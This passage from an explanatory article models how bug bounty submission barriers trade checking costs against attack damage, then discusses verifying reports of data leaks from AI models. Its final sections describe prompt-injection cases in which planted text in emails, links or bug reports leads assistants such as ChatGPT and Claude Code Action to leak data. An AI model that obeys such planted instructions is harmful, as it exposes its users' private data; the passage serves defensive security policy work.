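| **Total at a burden of 0.4** | 16.80 | 15.75 |

With free checking, the barrier saves the company 2.38 in bounties but adds 3.56 in damage, so it loses 1.18. As checking becomes more expensive, the saving from having fewer reports grows. The two balance when the burden is the loss divided by the drop in effort:

(14.28 − 13.10) ÷ (9.25 − 3.68) = about 0.21

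The barrier is worthwhile when the checking burden is above 0.21. If a break-in causes a loss of only 10 units, the threshold falls to about 0.12, so the checking burden must be heavier before barriers make sense for a company with more to lose.

The platform could easily miss the harm. Below the threshold, the testers who stay win more often and each earn more, so the platform's figures improve while the company becomes less safe.

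These results assume that the company leaves its bounty unchanged. If it adjusts the bounty to suit the new rules, the barrier never lowers its total cost in the main example, because the company could have discouraged testers more cheaply by offering a smaller bounty. At a burden of 0.2, the company's best response to the higher barrier is to raise the bounty from 17.34 to 19.67. That brings back some testers, but the total cost still rises from 14.56 to 14.99.

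### Testing a barrier with a company's own records

A company cannot observe attackers' efforts, but it can count its own reports and expenses. Oyama and colleagues show that a barrier has definitely helped if:

savings on checking and bounties > cost of a break-in × drop in valid severe reports

Suppose a new rule saves a company $200,000 a year, and valid severe reports fall from 12 to 8. If a break-in costs the company $40,000, the four missing reports could cost it at most $160,000, so the rule paid off. If a break-in costs $100,000, the possible damage is $400,000, and the test can't show whether the rule paid off because attackers might have found all four flaws or none of them.

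The test assumes the worst case because companies rarely have enough break-ins to measure the true effect. In the main example, a company would need about 13 reports to detect the fall in reporting, but about 112 break-ins to detect the rise in successful attacks.

The threshold of 0.21 should not guide any real decision, because the researchers chose the example's values to match the earlier paper and did not measure any company. All 14 sets of values they tried produced a threshold, but when they reduced attackers' profits to more plausible levels, the threshold fell to between 0.03 and 0.20.

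The model also leaves out junk reports, which the platforms introduced the barriers to stop. A rule that removes 1,000 invented reports and drives away one good tester would therefore look worse in the model than it is. The model also assumes that every report takes the same effort to check, although a reviewer can dismiss an obviously bad one in minutes.

A third weakness is that attackers and testers may not be racing to find the same flaws, in which case losing testers would not help attackers much. Oyama and colleagues cite research by RAND, a policy institute, which estimated that less than 1% of flaws known to one party became known to another within 90 days, and about 40% within 14 years. AI may have raised these figures, since people who use the same tools tend to find the same flaws. Stenberg now sees detailed duplicate reports that he thinks separate people could not have written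 without AI.

The company in the model pays for both checking and break-ins. At curl, the maintainers check the reports, but users would suffer most of the damage from an attack. A month without reports can therefore be a good decision for the maintainers even if the public loses more than the maintainers gain.

A filter that removes only junk would be better than any barrier, because it reduces checking without discouraging good testers. HackerOne has added AI tools that help its customers validate reports, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. Such a filter would do little for curl now, because most of the reports it receives are accurate and the time goes into assessing and fixing the problems they describe.

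### Checking reports of leaks

A tester can use two test accounts to prove that a permission check is missing, even under strict proof requirements, but a leak through a model might appear in only one attempt out of 20. A reviewer who tries such an attack five times will miss the leak about three times in four, and may close a valid report. If reviewers closed every report they couldn't reproduce in five tries, a newcomer who used all four initial submissions at GitHub on leaks like this would have a 36% chance of seeing every one closed. At Bugcrowd, ten such reports would have an 8% chance of all being rejected, and ten straight rejections are enough to trigger a review of the account.

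Leak reports are also easier to fake. A report about a crash can include a program the reviewer can run, but the evidence for a leak is often just a transcript, which a chatbot can invent.

The company can solve both problems for planted-text attacks by controlling the victim's account itself. It could set up a mailbox containing a canary, have its assistant process new messages every hour, and give testers only the address. Software could then confirm even a rare leak by checking the canary a tester submits. Checking these reports would take almost no work, so the company would have little reason to make them harder to submit.

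Leaks of memorized private text, or of data that surfaces at random from another customer's account, are harder to prove because a tester could strengthen the proof only by collecting more strangers' data. The company could instead ask the tester for the time, account and model version, then look up the conversation in its own logs. This check would expose an invented transcript in seconds, so reviewers would search for the person described only if the conversation really took place.

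GitHub's rules also limit which planted-text attacks qualify for a reward. In May 2026 GitHub said it generally would not treat prompt injection as a flaw when the user chose to give the malicious content to an AI tool, because the user had decided to trust it. Under that rule, the Muse flaw that worked only after a user asked the agent to read a link would probably earn nothing. Meged's attacks should still qualify, because Claude Code Action read strangers' bug reports automatically. Babo's email attack on ChatGPT falls between the two, since the victim asked for help with their mail but did not choose the message containing the instructions.
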